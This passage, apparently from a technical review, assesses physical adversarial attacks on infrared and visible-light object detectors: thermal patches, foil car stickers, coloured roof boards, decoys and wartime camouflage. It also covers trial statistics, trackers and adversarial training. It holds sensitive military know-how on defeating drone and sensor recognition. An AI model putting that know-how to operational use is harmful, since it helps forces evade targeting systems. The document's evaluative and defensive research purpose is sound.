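A success rate does not measure the false detections that a lower threshold adds. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) recommends no single metric, and lists the mean number of false detections per frame alongside the share of targets found. Suppose a detector running at 30 frames a second draws a false box in one frame in 1,000 at a threshold of 0.5, and in one frame in 50 at 0.3. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would increase the false boxes the operator sees from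 about two a minute to 36. Software that waits for a box to appear in several consecutive frames would remove most of the random ones, but it could still accept a false box on a warm rock, because the rock stays in place from frame to frame.

Average precision covers a range of confidence thresholds, so it gives a rough idea of whether lowering the threshold would help. In the simulated attacks by Yong and colleagues, YOLOv3's average precision fell only from 100% to about 91%. Most of the patched people must still have ranked above nearly all the false boxes, so a lower threshold would have recovered them with few false alarms. Average precision fell to 30% for RetinaNet and 21% for Faster R-CNN, so lowering the threshold would have worked badly for those detectors.

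Each of these images showed one person, which leaves less room for false alarms than a cluttered battlefield would. Neither of the two main trials reports false alarms for its field recordings, so readers cannot calculate how many a threshold of 0.1 would have produced.

### Range and angle

The Fourier patch became less effective as the person came closer. Yong and colleagues suggest that this is because the detector then picks up more detail of the body. If that holds for other targets, an approaching drone might miss a target from afar but find it later, and a trial that reports only the far distances would not show this.

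The insulated coats showed the opposite pattern. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports a success rate above 78% from 3 to 8 metres, which fell quickly beyond that. The team had designed the coat in simulation for distances of 2.5 to 5 metres. Each attack may work best when the person appears about as large as in the images used to design it.

The Fourier results varied with more than distance. In separate tests at 20 metres, with a threshold of 0.5, the patch succeeded 44% of the time with a moving camera, 74% with a moving person and 96% with a person standing still at night. On the person's back it reached 100%. In the walk, the success rate was 31% for the distance band that includes 20 metres. That band also covers closer positions, where the patch was weaker, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. At a threshold of 0.3, no test at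 20 metres exceeded 48%.

Angle can matter as much as range. From 4 metres, the unified patch fooled both cameras 73.5% of the time from the front, 67% at 15 degrees to the side and 46.5% at 30 degrees. The coat's success rate stayed above 77% all the way round because it has insulating squares on every side. The Fourier patch was demonstrated only up to 15 degrees to either side, so its performance against a camera that circles the target is unknown.

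A detector can also fail at a new range without any attack. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the US Army's mid-wave infrared videos of vehicles at 1 to 2.5 kilometres. Its average precision was 99.6% on other frames from the same distances. At 3 kilometres, its average precision was 37.7% and it found only 44% of the vehicles. Anyone who tested a patch on this detector at 3 kilometres without also filming the bare vehicle could report a success rate above 50% even if the patch did nothing.

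### A patch that changes its pattern

AdvDyn, by Chen and colleagues, addresses a weakness of all fixed patches, which can't change when the wearer walks into a different background. Its array has 24 panels in six rows of four, and applying 2.5 volts in one direction or the other switches a panel between a higher and a lower emissivity. Each panel has its own control, so the array can show one pattern in front of vegetation and another in front of buildings.

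The software calculates the patterns using the detector's feature maps, the intermediate results used to identify what is in the image. The stated aim is to make the features of the patched person resemble those of the background and differ from those of the same person without a patch. The software also limits each cell of the pattern to one of two values, since a panel has only two useful states.

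The team first pasted an eight-by-six pattern into stored thermal images. The success rates varied widely between detectors.

| Detector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 85.83% |
| SSD | 82.02% |
| YOLOv5 | 81.18% |
| YOLOv3 variant | 78.59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.57% |
| DETR | 49.54% |
| YOLOv8 | 23.95% |

Chen and colleagues summarise these as an average of 65.81%, which describes none of the seven detectors well. A force using YOLOv8 would still have found about three-quarters of the people it could find without the patch. Changing the detection software could thus weaken the attack more than most changes of distance or angle, but the paper has no field results for YOLOv8.

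The ranking also depends on the measure. In the table, the patch has a lower success rate against Faster R-CNN than against YOLOv5, but Faster R-CNN's average precision fell further, to 14% compared with 38% for YOLOv5. The patch may have caused Faster R-CNN to produce many badly placed or false boxes, which a count of missed people doesn't include.

### Foil results and array results

The field trials used two kinds of hardware: an electronic array and fixed patches of aluminium foil and insulating tape. Most of the high figures come from the patches, which can't switch, so someone has to take one off and put on another. The table lists their results separately from the array's.

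| Hardware and pattern | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94.45% | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Foil, country pattern | 93.26% | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Foil, city pattern | 93.68% | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Array, country pattern | – | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Array, city pattern | – | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The field trials used a threshold of 0.3, which is stricter for the attacker than in most earlier work. All three foil patterns still succeeded about 94% of the time indoors. The country pattern's success rate fell from 91.18% in open country to 31.03% in a city, a difference that an indoor trial would not have shown.

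Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to background texture. Leaves produce fine detail and buildings produce long lines, and each pattern disturbs the features that matter in its own setting. A loss of thermal contrast can't explain the drop unless the team filmed the two patterns in different weather. Foil reflects its surroundings, which could change its contrast and weaken a patch, but the city pattern used the same material and succeeded 80.43% of the time in the city.

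The array's best results are 82.35% in open country and 56.25% in the city. The abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55% for switching, but the closest figure in the tables is 91.18%, for a foil patch. The text also gives the country foil a 28.4% advantage over the general one, but the table shows a difference of 8.8 percentage points.

The array probably did worse than foil for two reasons. It has half as many cells as the foil pattern, and in simulation this coarser grid lowered success by about 7 points. Its panels also differ by only 2–3 °C in the thermal image. When the team gave the simulated patch a grey level close to that of its surroundings, success fell to 35%.

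The paper puts the benefit of switching at 13 to 15%, the difference between using the right and the wrong pattern in the same place. But a wearer who couldn't switch would pick the best single pattern. For someone who spends equal time in the country and the city, the array would succeed 69.3% of the time with switching and 62.4% with the city pattern throughout, a benefit of about 7 points.

The available weather tests are milder than these changes of background. The coat succeeded 78% of the time in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog. The camera stood only a few metres away, with little fog in between, so the fog result can't be applied to a sensor a kilometre away. The same team notes that above about 30 °C the insulating squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades.

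### Bare targets and plain patches

The coat trial included both controls a test needs, an ordinary coat and one with the same insulating squares placed at random. Eight volunteers wore three kinds of clothing and turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a camera.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Coat with 36 squares at random | 26.53% | 23.03% |
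| Coat with 36 squares in the calculated layout | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The layout accounts for about 54 points indoors, far more than the insulation. If the detector still missed everyone it had missed in ordinary coats, the calculated layout hid 79% of the other people indoors.

In the Fourier trial, a second person without a patch stood or walked nearby, and the detector found that person with high confidence. This shows that the detector worked in the scene, but not what a plain rectangle of the same cold material would have done. Wei and colleagues did test circles, squares and other ordinary shapes in simulation. These succeeded 5.23% of the time, compared with 73.33% for the calculated outline. However, an image counted as a success only if both cameras' detectors failed, which makes any weak patch look weaker.

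For AdvDyn, random patches succeeded 5.43% of the time against YOLOv5, again in simulation. The field trial did not test a random or plain patch. Without a patch, the detector found 98.7% of people at 2 to 8 metres, but the paper does not report this rate separately for the countryside and the city.

The pattern designed for the other setting can partly serve as a control for the foil itself, since it is made of the same material. In the city, the country pattern succeeded 31% of the time and the city pattern 80%, so roughly 49 points depended on the choice of pattern. In open country, the city pattern succeeded 69% of the time, and the country pattern added only 23 points. Much of the success in open country may therefore come from wearing foil of any pattern.

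### How many trials a video contains

The AdvDyn team recorded 24 indoor sequences of 100 frames each. Suppose a patch succeeds in 2,200 of the 2,400 frames, or 92%. If every frame were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would be 90.5% to 92.7%. But a person hidden in one frame is very likely to be hidden in the next, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

At the other extreme, a tester can treat each sequence as a single trial. If the patch succeeds in 22 of 24 sequences, the rate is again 92%, but the interval runs from about 74% to 98%. This would rule out a true success rate of 50%, but not 80% or 95%.

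The number of independent measurements usually lies between these extremes, and the tester can estimate it by measuring how long the frames stay correlated. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of image quality in streamed video, found correlation times of about 6 frames in one clip and 47 in another. With those correlation times, 100 frames would contain about 17 independent measurements in the first case and two in the second.

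Even frames far apart in one video share the same person, clothing, weather and background. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which evaluates models that predict video, deals with this by resampling whole videos. For a patch trial, this means drawing 24 sequences at random from the 24 recorded, allowing repeats, and calculating the success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Recordings made at the same place with and without the patch should stay together in each draw, so that the interval for the difference between them is also correct.

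Detector tests can have the same problem. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) points out that successive frames in the US Army vehicle videos are almost identical. This similarity probably raised the 99.6% score that Safdar and colleagues measured at familiar distances, just as similar images raise accuracies on randomly split MSTAR data.

Neither of the two main papers reports enough counts to calculate a proper confidence interval for its outdoor results. Yong and colleagues don't state how many walks or frames their table is based on. At a normal walking pace, a person crosses each ten-metre band in about seven seconds, so the table's 100% figure could come from seven seconds of video.

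The array's percentages would fit counts as small as 42 and 35 out of 51 in open country, and 27 and 20 out of 48 in the city. With those counts, the right pattern's lead in each place would be only seven images, which could easily be chance, though the actual counts may have been larger multiples of these. The foil's fall from 91.18% to 31.03% would be too large to be chance even if the counts were only 31 out of 34 and 9 out of 29, provided that the images were reasonably independent.

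### Losing a frame or losing a track

Military and civilian systems often pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame. The tracker also predicts where an object will be next, so it can bridge short gaps in detection. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied trackers for self-driving cars with the commonly recommended settings. At 30 frames a second, the tracker drops an object only after 60 frames without a detection. They concluded that an attack that only hides the object needs a success rate of at least 98% per frame.

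If frames were independent, a patch that works in 90% of frames would have about a 0.2% chance (0.9⁶⁰) of working in 60 consecutive frames. For a patch that works in 98% of frames, the chance would be about 30%. Real failures come in clusters, so long runs of success are more common than this calculation suggests. This correlation between frames helps the attacker here, although it also makes a trial less informative.

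The 98% applies to an object the tracker already follows. With the same settings, a new track starts only after six detections in a row. If a vehicle is patched before it comes into view, the patch only has to prevent six detections in a row, which is much easier. If the patch succeeds 90% of the time in each frame and frames are independent, the chance of six detections in a row is one in a million. A trial should therefore include both a target that is patched from the start and one that the tracker has already found.

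The choice of tracker can matter more than the success rate per frame. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterned clothing against daylight cameras. In simulated images, the detector YOLOv2 missed the wearer 90% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% for white, grey and random patterns. The team then measured how often four trackers failed.

| Tracker | Ordinary clothing | Adversarial clothing |
|---|---|---|
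| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% |
| DeepSORT | 7.69% | 56.72% |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% |

SiamRPN++ lost little performance because it uses no detector. It compares each new frame with a stored image of the target, so someone or something has to mark the target first. A drone whose operator selects a vehicle for the software to follow may work in a similar way, and a tester would learn little about such a drone from a patch that defeats a detector.

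Neither the Fourier trial nor the AdvDyn trial included a tracker. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues for testing with one, because an attack can break one track into pieces or create tracks of objects that don't exist. It uses standard tracking scores that combine missed objects, false objects and identity changes. For a hidden target, the longest gap in the track, in seconds, is easier to interpret, because an operator can compare it with the time a weapon or drone needs to act.

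### A checklist for the next claim

- Threshold: success rates at several thresholds, with the false alarms per frame at each.
- Range: the target's height in pixels as well as its distance, down to the closest approach.
- Angle: every direction and height from which the sensor could look, with separate results for each.
- Background: at least one setting that the designers didn't use when they calculated the pattern.
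- Weather: air temperature, sun and wind, and the apparent temperature of the patch and of the surface beside it.
- Plain-patch baseline: the same material, area and position without the calculated pattern, and the bare target on a matching run.
- Independent trials: the number of separate recordings, targets and days, and a confidence interval based on recordings instead of frames.
- Frame or track: the longest gap in detection, and whether a tracker dropped the target or never started to follow it.

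## Military targets, several sensors and ordinary camouflage

Chen and colleagues present AdvDyn as a way to help military equipment survive on the battlefield, but they tested it on individual pedestrians with a long-wave camera. Most other thermal trials have similar limits. A tank is far larger than a person, heats up differently, and is more likely to face a sensor looking down from a kilometre away than one a few metres in front of it.

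### How larger targets differ

A vehicle has a few very hot parts, while a person is fairly evenly warm. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated panels as cues for thermal detectors. These cues change within a day. A parked truck may show only warm panels, but after an hour's drive its engine cover and exhaust are hot too. A pattern designed for one of these states also has to work in the others.

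The hot parts stand out most in the mid-wave band. By Planck's law, a surface at 150 °C emits about 33 times as much as one at 27 °C at a wavelength of 4 µm, but only about 4 times as much at 10 µm. A pattern that breaks up a warm hull in a long-wave image may therefore leave the exhaust clearly visible in a mid-wave one. Insulating the hot panel doesn't solve this, because the engine must still release its waste heat.

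A drone looks down on the roof, which reflects the sky, so the contrast of a foil patch depends on the weather. On a roof at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.8, foil with an emissivity of 0.1 looks about 35 degrees colder than the roof under a clear sky with an apparent temperature of −20 °C. Under low cloud at 12 °C, it looks only about 13 degrees colder.

Distance limits how fine a pattern can be. With the 640-pixel camera from the earlier example, a board 1.2 metres wide is only about two pixels across at one kilometre, so its pattern is lost. A telephoto lens would restore the detail, but an attacker rarely knows which lens the drone carries.

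Ships and aircraft are larger still, and *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) notes that they are hard to hide under nets. It proposes laying a patch on top of them instead, but that work used visible images. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial camouflage for warships in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*. Published thermal field trials on ships or aircraft are hard to find.

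### Two real cars

The closest physical test on a full-sized vehicle used infrared car stickers. Zhu and colleagues photographed a Mercedes with a thermal camera while its engine was running and wrapped the images around a 3D computer model of the car. They then optimised five foil shapes for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear, with full access to the Faster R-CNN detector.

For the field trial, they filmed two cars of this model, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. The table gives the percentage of cars that Faster R-CNN missed at a threshold of 0.6.

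| Stickers | Engine running | Engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 1.86 |
| Random shapes | 6.21 | 5.72 |
| Optimised shapes | 91.49 | 88.42 |

The detector found nearly every bare car, and random shapes made little difference, so the calculated layout accounts for about 85 points with the engine running. This is stronger evidence than most pedestrian trials offer, but the 3,688 images come from only 30 independent videos, an average of five for each of the six conditions in the table.

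The averages also combine car parks above and below ground, so they can't show whether foil loses its contrast underground. It should once a car has stood there for an hour and its temperature approaches that of the walls and ceiling.

The trial provides little evidence about drones because the camera stood on a tripod at a height of 1 to 2 metres, from which a car's roof is barely visible. For the measurements from above, the team used 1:24 scale models heated with hot water and placed on a turntable. The optimised stickers hid these models 84.86% of the time, but the detector also missed bare models 19.08% of the time.

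According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier infrared tests on vehicles also used model cars, including the video test in which Wei, Yu and Huang measured a success rate of 92.8%. Their result therefore doesn't show how well the attack works on a car with a real engine.

### Drones and military ranges

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, put the camera in the air. The team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, printed coloured patterns on foam boards 1.2 metres square, laid them on car roofs and filmed them with drones that carry both visible and thermal cameras. The boards need no foil or heating, because dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones and become warmer. The paper models the surface temperature as

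T = (αG/εσ + T_a⁴)^¼

Here α is the fraction of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the sunlight's power per square metre, and T_a is the air temperature in kelvin. With α at 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white, an emissivity of 0.9 and 800 W/m² of sunlight on a day at 25 °C, black is about 61 degrees hotter than white by this formula. The formula leaves out the heat that moving air carries away. Including it, at the rate used earlier for a wind of 5 m/s, reduces the difference to about 19 degrees. The difference fades after dark. The researchers argue that the effect persists under cloud, but this is true only by day, and the contrast is lower.

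To predict the thermal pattern, they photographed boards with colour gradients in both bands and trained a small network to convert each colour into a thermal grey level. This let them optimise the colours in software against both detectors at once. In real-world tests, the optimised boards succeeded 71.5% of the time against the visible detector and 75.6% against the infrared one. Single-colour boards reached at most 5.5% and 10.9%, so covering part of the roof was not enough. The boards worked at distances of about 10 to 100 metres if the angle between board and camera was below roughly 50 to 60 degrees. The main text does not give the number of flights or frames, so the uncertainty in these results is unknown.

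The study with the most military data, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), altered images digitally instead of using a physical patch. It used visible and mid-wave infrared videos of seven Soviet-made military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle to show all its sides, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, calculated a single pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 grey levels and added it to every video frame.

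A pattern calculated only from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the detector's mean average precision at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. A pattern calculated from two of the vehicles did the same for the other seven. To carry out this file attack, the attacker needs the detector's weights and a way into the video stream between camera and detector. Van Lier and colleagues say an attacker could get the weights through insiders, cyber theft or captured hardware, but they consider success unlikely overall because military systems have several layers of security.

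Two further studies are simulations. The patch by Huang and colleagues, a disc of materials with different emissivities, fooled five detectors between 64% and 82% of the time on drone images of vehicles. Across simulated snow, desert and city nights, the rates fell to between 53.5% and 59%. The simulation leaves out reflected radiation and probably exaggerates the contrast. *AirflowAttack* (2026) adds patterns that imitate hot, turbulent air to infrared images from above to mislead vision-language models. An attacker would still have to produce that turbulence over a real target.

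| Work | Target | Camera and distance | Physical change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Two real cars | Thermal, from the ground at short range | Yes, foil |
| Long and colleagues | Cars | Visible and thermal, from drones at 10–100 m | Yes, coloured boards |
| van Lier and colleagues | Military and civilian vehicles | Visible and mid-wave, at 1–5 km | No, image file |
| Huang and colleagues | Vehicles seen by drones | Visible and long-wave | No, simulated |

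None of these tests put a physical patch on a military vehicle in front of a mid-wave camera a kilometre away.

### What a second sensor does

Suppose a drone runs one detector on its visible images and another on its thermal images, and reports a vehicle when either detector finds one. A patch then has to defeat both detectors to hide the vehicle. If it hides a fraction a of vehicles from one detector and b from the other, the fraction hidden from both lies between a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b. For the coloured boards, with rates of 71.5% and 75.6%, that is between 47% and 71.5%, or 54% if the two detectors fail independently.

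If the drone instead reports only vehicles that both detectors find, the attacker needs only one detector to fail. The boards would then hide 93% of vehicles, again assuming the detectors fail independently. A force might choose this rule to reduce false alarms, so adding a second sensor doesn't automatically make a system harder to fool.

A combined success rate for two sensors can be the average of their separate rates or the share of targets hidden from both. For YOLOv8, Long and colleagues report 63.0% on visible images, 67.4% on infrared ones and 65.2% combined. The combined figure appears to be an average, since it is exactly halfway between the other two and at most 63.0% of the vehicles can have been hidden from both. The unified patch by Wei and colleagues met the stricter test mentioned earlier, in which both detectors have to fail. They optimised the patch's outline, which both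 kinds of camera can record, and their software checked both detectors' scores throughout so that neither was neglected.

Another approach uses a separate material for each camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing with the visible and thermal materials side by side, because overlapping them would weaken the visible pattern. The drawback is that each material covers only part of the garment.

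Many newer systems feed both images into one network that combines their features before deciding. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested attacks on one such network, COMO. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on stored image pairs.

| Attack | Vehicles from drones | Street scenes | Pedestrians at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.3 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
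| Unified patch | 39.1 | 51.2 | 22.8 |
| CDUPatch | 54.5 | 44.4 | 24.3 |
| CamoShift | 64.2 | 65.8 | 57.3 |

The researchers conclude that when a patch weakens the evidence in one image, the other image often still has enough to locate the target. Their own attack, CamoShift, therefore also moves the vehicle in the thermal image. Software cuts the vehicle out, fills the hole with background and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away, so the two images no longer match. In a separate analysis on the drone images, this step raised the attack's success rate from 44.2% to 60.2%.

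An attacker on the ground can't move a vehicle in only one of two images. CamoShift justifies the shift by differences in exposure time or frame rate between the cameras, which matter when a vehicle is moving. At 15 m/s, a car travels half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, or about nine pixels at 100 metres with the example camera. The effect disappears for a parked vehicle. CamoShift is therefore better evidence that fused detectors depend on accurate alignment than that a camouflaged vehicle could escape them.

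### Hidden from one sensor, obvious to another

A material that reduces one signal often increases another. Full sunlight carries roughly twice as much power at 3–5 µm as a surface at 27 °C emits in that band, so crumpled foil that looks cold in a long-wave image can glint in a mid-wave image, as well as in visible light.

Foil also affects radar. Even the thin film on the Mercedes is about a hundred times as thick as the depth to which X-band waves penetrate aluminium, so it reflects them like solid metal. This changes little on a flat steel door, but on a fabric cover or a wooden shed it could create a bright radar echo where there was almost none. Foam boards, by contrast, let radar waves through almost unchanged to the metal roof below.

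The same conflict arises between two detectors that use the same camera. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) designed 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in visible images from above. The patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles. An opponent could train a second detector to find the patches, and so locate the vehicles.

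Work that covers radar as well is rare. Spectroscopy magazine describes a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper on a camouflage whose patterns imitate natural surroundings at visible, thermal and microwave wavelengths. The average structural similarity among the patterns was 0.52, where 1 means identical. As materials research, the paper shows that one surface can be designed for several bands but includes no success rate against a recogniser.

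### Camouflage and deception in recent wars

Armed forces use simpler methods, and the evidence for them comes mainly from news reports. These reports are more reliable evidence that a method is in use than of what it fooled. The same disguise can affect a person, an older matching program and a neural network differently.

**People.** Trench Art, a newsletter on the war in Ukraine, reports that Russian infantry near Lyman draped thermal blankets over their shoulders on a night advance to hide from drones with thermal cameras. A blanket can make a soldier look colder than the ground. One with an outer surface at 15 °C and an emissivity of 0.2, facing a clear sky at −20 °C, appears to be at about −12 °C. Against ground at 10 °C, an operator would see a dark moving shape, even if a detector trained on warm people missed it.

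Decoys can fool people for a time. Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes, reports that a Russian Lancet drone destroyed a decoy Leopard 2A4 tank in Donetsk Oblast in 2024. The strike does not show whether an operator or software made the mistake. The same article describes what appeared to be a group of Russian T-72 tanks until a closer view from a Ukrainian drone showed that they were inflatable.

**Older matching programs.** A classic matching program slides a stored picture of the target over the scene and calculates how well the two correlate. If s is the standard deviation of the target's own thermal pattern and n that of unrelated clutter, the correlation at the right place is about

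ρ = s / √(s² + n²)

With s = 10 degrees and n = 3, ρ is 0.96. A camouflage net that reduces s to 3 degrees lowers ρ to 0.71, and one that reduces s to 1 degree lowers it to 0.32. An adversarial patch that covers 12% of the target and has contrast similar to the target's own lowers ρ by only about 12%, because the patch's effect depends on features that a neural network has learned.

The clearest wartime case of jamming involves older kinds of sensors. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) describes devices that Russian Iskander-M missiles release in flight. The devices transmit radio signals to confuse the radars tracking the missile and give off heat to attract interceptors. Because they target radar tracking and heat seeking, they provide no evidence about neural networks that classify SAR images.

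Chapple of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reports in *Zebra Trucks* (2026) that Russia has painted military vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. This is the simplest and best documented attempt to confuse AI with paint. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told the broadcaster that such vehicles no longer resemble the images in the training data. Painting stripes requires no knowledge of the model, but Humphreys expects any particular pattern to work only briefly.

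*Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026), an article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, reports that many doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions. Both views can be right, since stripes may stop the software from marking a truck while making the truck easier for an operator to spot. Neither article gives detection rates with and without stripes. The stripes may also show up in thermal images on sunny days, though a steel body would blur narrow ones.

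### Decoys built for several sensors

Good decoys imitate more than a target's outline. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes dummies with rotating antennas, radio emitters and metal parts that give a plausible heat signature. TWZ's *Ukraine's Air Defense Decoys Keep Getting Better* reports realistic copies of IRIS-T missile launchers and Sentinel radars.

Forces News describes inflatable vehicles that take minutes to set up and contain a heat source. It says the heat source makes them resemble real vehicles on radar, but heat doesn't change a radar echo, so a decoy needs metal or reflectors for that. Just a few hundred watts can keep a dummy's engine deck noticeably warmer than still air.

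A manufacturer's figures show the limits of such imitation. Fiorenza (2023), of the defence publication Janes, reports that the Czech company Inflatech's inflatable Leopard 2A4 weighs 44 kilograms. The company lists its granularity as 0.2 metres for optical sensors, 0.6 metres for thermal ones and 4 metres for electronic ones. If granularity means the finest detail the decoy reproduces, the decoy should be detailed enough for the example thermal camera at about a kilometre, where a pixel covers 0.55 metres, but not at 200 metres. A radar with 0.3-metre resolution would resolve much finer detail than the decoy reproduces, unless the company's figure for electronic sensors refers to something other than imaging radar.

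The number of decoys can matter more than their realism. An Associated Press investigation, *Operation False Target*, found that a Russian factory was making hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences. On the ground, if each real tank has three convincing dummies, a single random strike on one of the four has a 25% chance of hitting the real one. A patch that hides the tank from three out of four passing drones leaves each drone the same 25% chance of detecting it. Dummies also use up the opponent's weapons, but a patch needs less transport and doesn't draw fire to the area.

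### Optimised patterns or ordinary deception

The car stickers are the best evidence that optimisation helps, because random shapes of the same foil had little effect on the real cars. Each sticker cost about 0.20 US dollars and stays on while the car is moving. A thermal net has to cover most of a vehicle to lower its contrast, and the crew usually has to remove it before driving.

Optimised patterns can also be less conspicuous than the early black-and-white ones. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed palette, which brings them closer to ordinary military camouflage. In tests on stored images, CamoShift worked about equally well with textures that imitate rust, dried mud or urban camouflage. However, *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that textures someone could realistically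 apply were less effective than unrestricted ones. Changing the vehicle's shape as well recovered much of the lost effectiveness.

Ordinary deception needs no model, weights or surrogate, and a change of software is less likely to defeat it. A net that removes most of the contrast works against people, matching programs and neural networks. Even crude foil can have some effect on a weak detector. In simulation, random shapes raised the share of cars that YOLOv3 missed from 25% to 50%. Corner reflectors can make a decoy plausible to a radar operator with a few strong echoes and no optimisation, but SAIPAS needed calculated positions to change a classifier's label reliably.

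Studies of camouflage and of adversarial patches are hard to compare because they measure different things. *A field-based method for evaluating thermal properties of static and mobile camouflage* (2018) measures the thermal contrast of nets outdoors, while papers on adversarial patches count missed detections. A fair trial would film the same vehicle on the same day bare, under a net, with foil placed at random and with foil in the calculated layout. It would then test a neural detector, a correlation matcher and human observers on the same recordings.

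## Hardening a recogniser and testing it again

The owner of a recogniser that fails under attack can retrain the network, filter its input, reject images that the sensor could not have produced, or wait for another view of the target. Each measure makes the system perform somewhat worse in ordinary use. Each also changes the system, so an old attack may fail only because it was designed for the earlier version. A test of a defence should therefore report accuracy on clean images, under the original attack, and under a new attack designed against the defended system.

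### Training on attacked images

The usual first step is adversarial training, which looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

The inner search is an attack, usually PGD, which the software repeats on every batch of training images against the network's current weights. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as long.

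*ARMOR* trained three networks this way with a limit of 8 grey levels, then attacked the finished networks with 20 steps of PGD, using the new weights. It used MSTAR and a set of radar images of ships in five classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, attacked | Ships, clean | Ships, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57 | 75.71 | 54.52 | 42.36 |
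| AlexNet | 92.29 | 75.42 | 44.96 | 39.04 |
| Two-Stream | 94.76 | 83.79 | 52.05 | 41.81 |

The networks score low on attacked ships mostly because they recognise ships badly even without an attack. If the images they already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack succeeded on 12% to 22% of the remaining MSTAR images and 13% to 22% of the remaining ship images. The comparison doesn't include the same networks without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

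Drones and satellites have little computing power, so engineers often remove parts of a network to make it faster. In the same experiments, doing this to Attn-CNN for a small processor reduced clean accuracy only from 97.53% to 97.15%, but reduced accuracy under attack from 75.71% to 70.76%. A tester who checked only clean images would have missed most of the damage, so attack tests need to use the version that will be deployed.

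An informed attacker can exceed the limit used in training or make a different kind of change, such as adding a reflector.

For thermal detectors, the inner search would look for the shape and position of a cold or hot patch instead of small changes to every pixel. Pasting random patches into the training images takes less computation but may not be enough. Random foil shapes had little effect on the detector in the trial with two real cars, so training only on random shapes would include few of the cases that defeat a detector. A detector that learns to accept people and vehicles with large cold gaps may also accept more background objects. The test must therefore count false alarms, as it does when the operator lowers the confidence threshold.

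### Training on simulated scatterers

Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet on images to which their scatterer attack, SMGAA, had added three adversarial scatterers each. For comparison, they trained a second copy on PGD images. The table gives the accuracy of each copy in per cent.

| Test | Normal training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
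| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, 4 grey levels | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on scatterers lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raised accuracy under three scatterers from 8.1% to 46.3%, but it also made the network more vulnerable to PGD. PGD training, the standard defence, gave almost no protection against scatterers. Three well-placed reflectors could therefore defeat a classifier nine times in ten even if its supplier reports 96.5% accuracy on clean images and 86.5% under PGD, provided that real reflectors behave like the simulated ones.

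The researchers seem to have recomputed the attacks for each network, since perturbations designed for the original would be unlikely to reduce a retrained copy's accuracy more than the original's. The training attack was much weaker than the test attack, starting from one set of scatterers instead of 100 and taking 20 steps instead of up to 90. A stronger attack during training might have helped more, but would have taken much more computing time.

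Rejecting uncertain answers would not have protected the hardened network. When three scatterers caused it to misclassify a target, its average confidence in the wrong class was still 80.7%, compared with 91.0% for the normal network.

In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50 network to resist both kinds of attack, using three versions of each image: a clean one, one altered by PGD, and one with three scatterers on the vehicle. They first trained the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They used supervised contrastive learning, which makes the lists similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. They then added a simple classifier and trained the whole network to name the vehicle.

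The hardened network's accuracy was 99.7% on clean images and 94.4% on attacked ones, compared with 99.6% and 44.5% for a normally trained ResNet50. Under PGD alone, its accuracy was 89.6%. If PGD and the scatterers each supplied half of the attacked images, its accuracy under the scatterers must have been about 99%.

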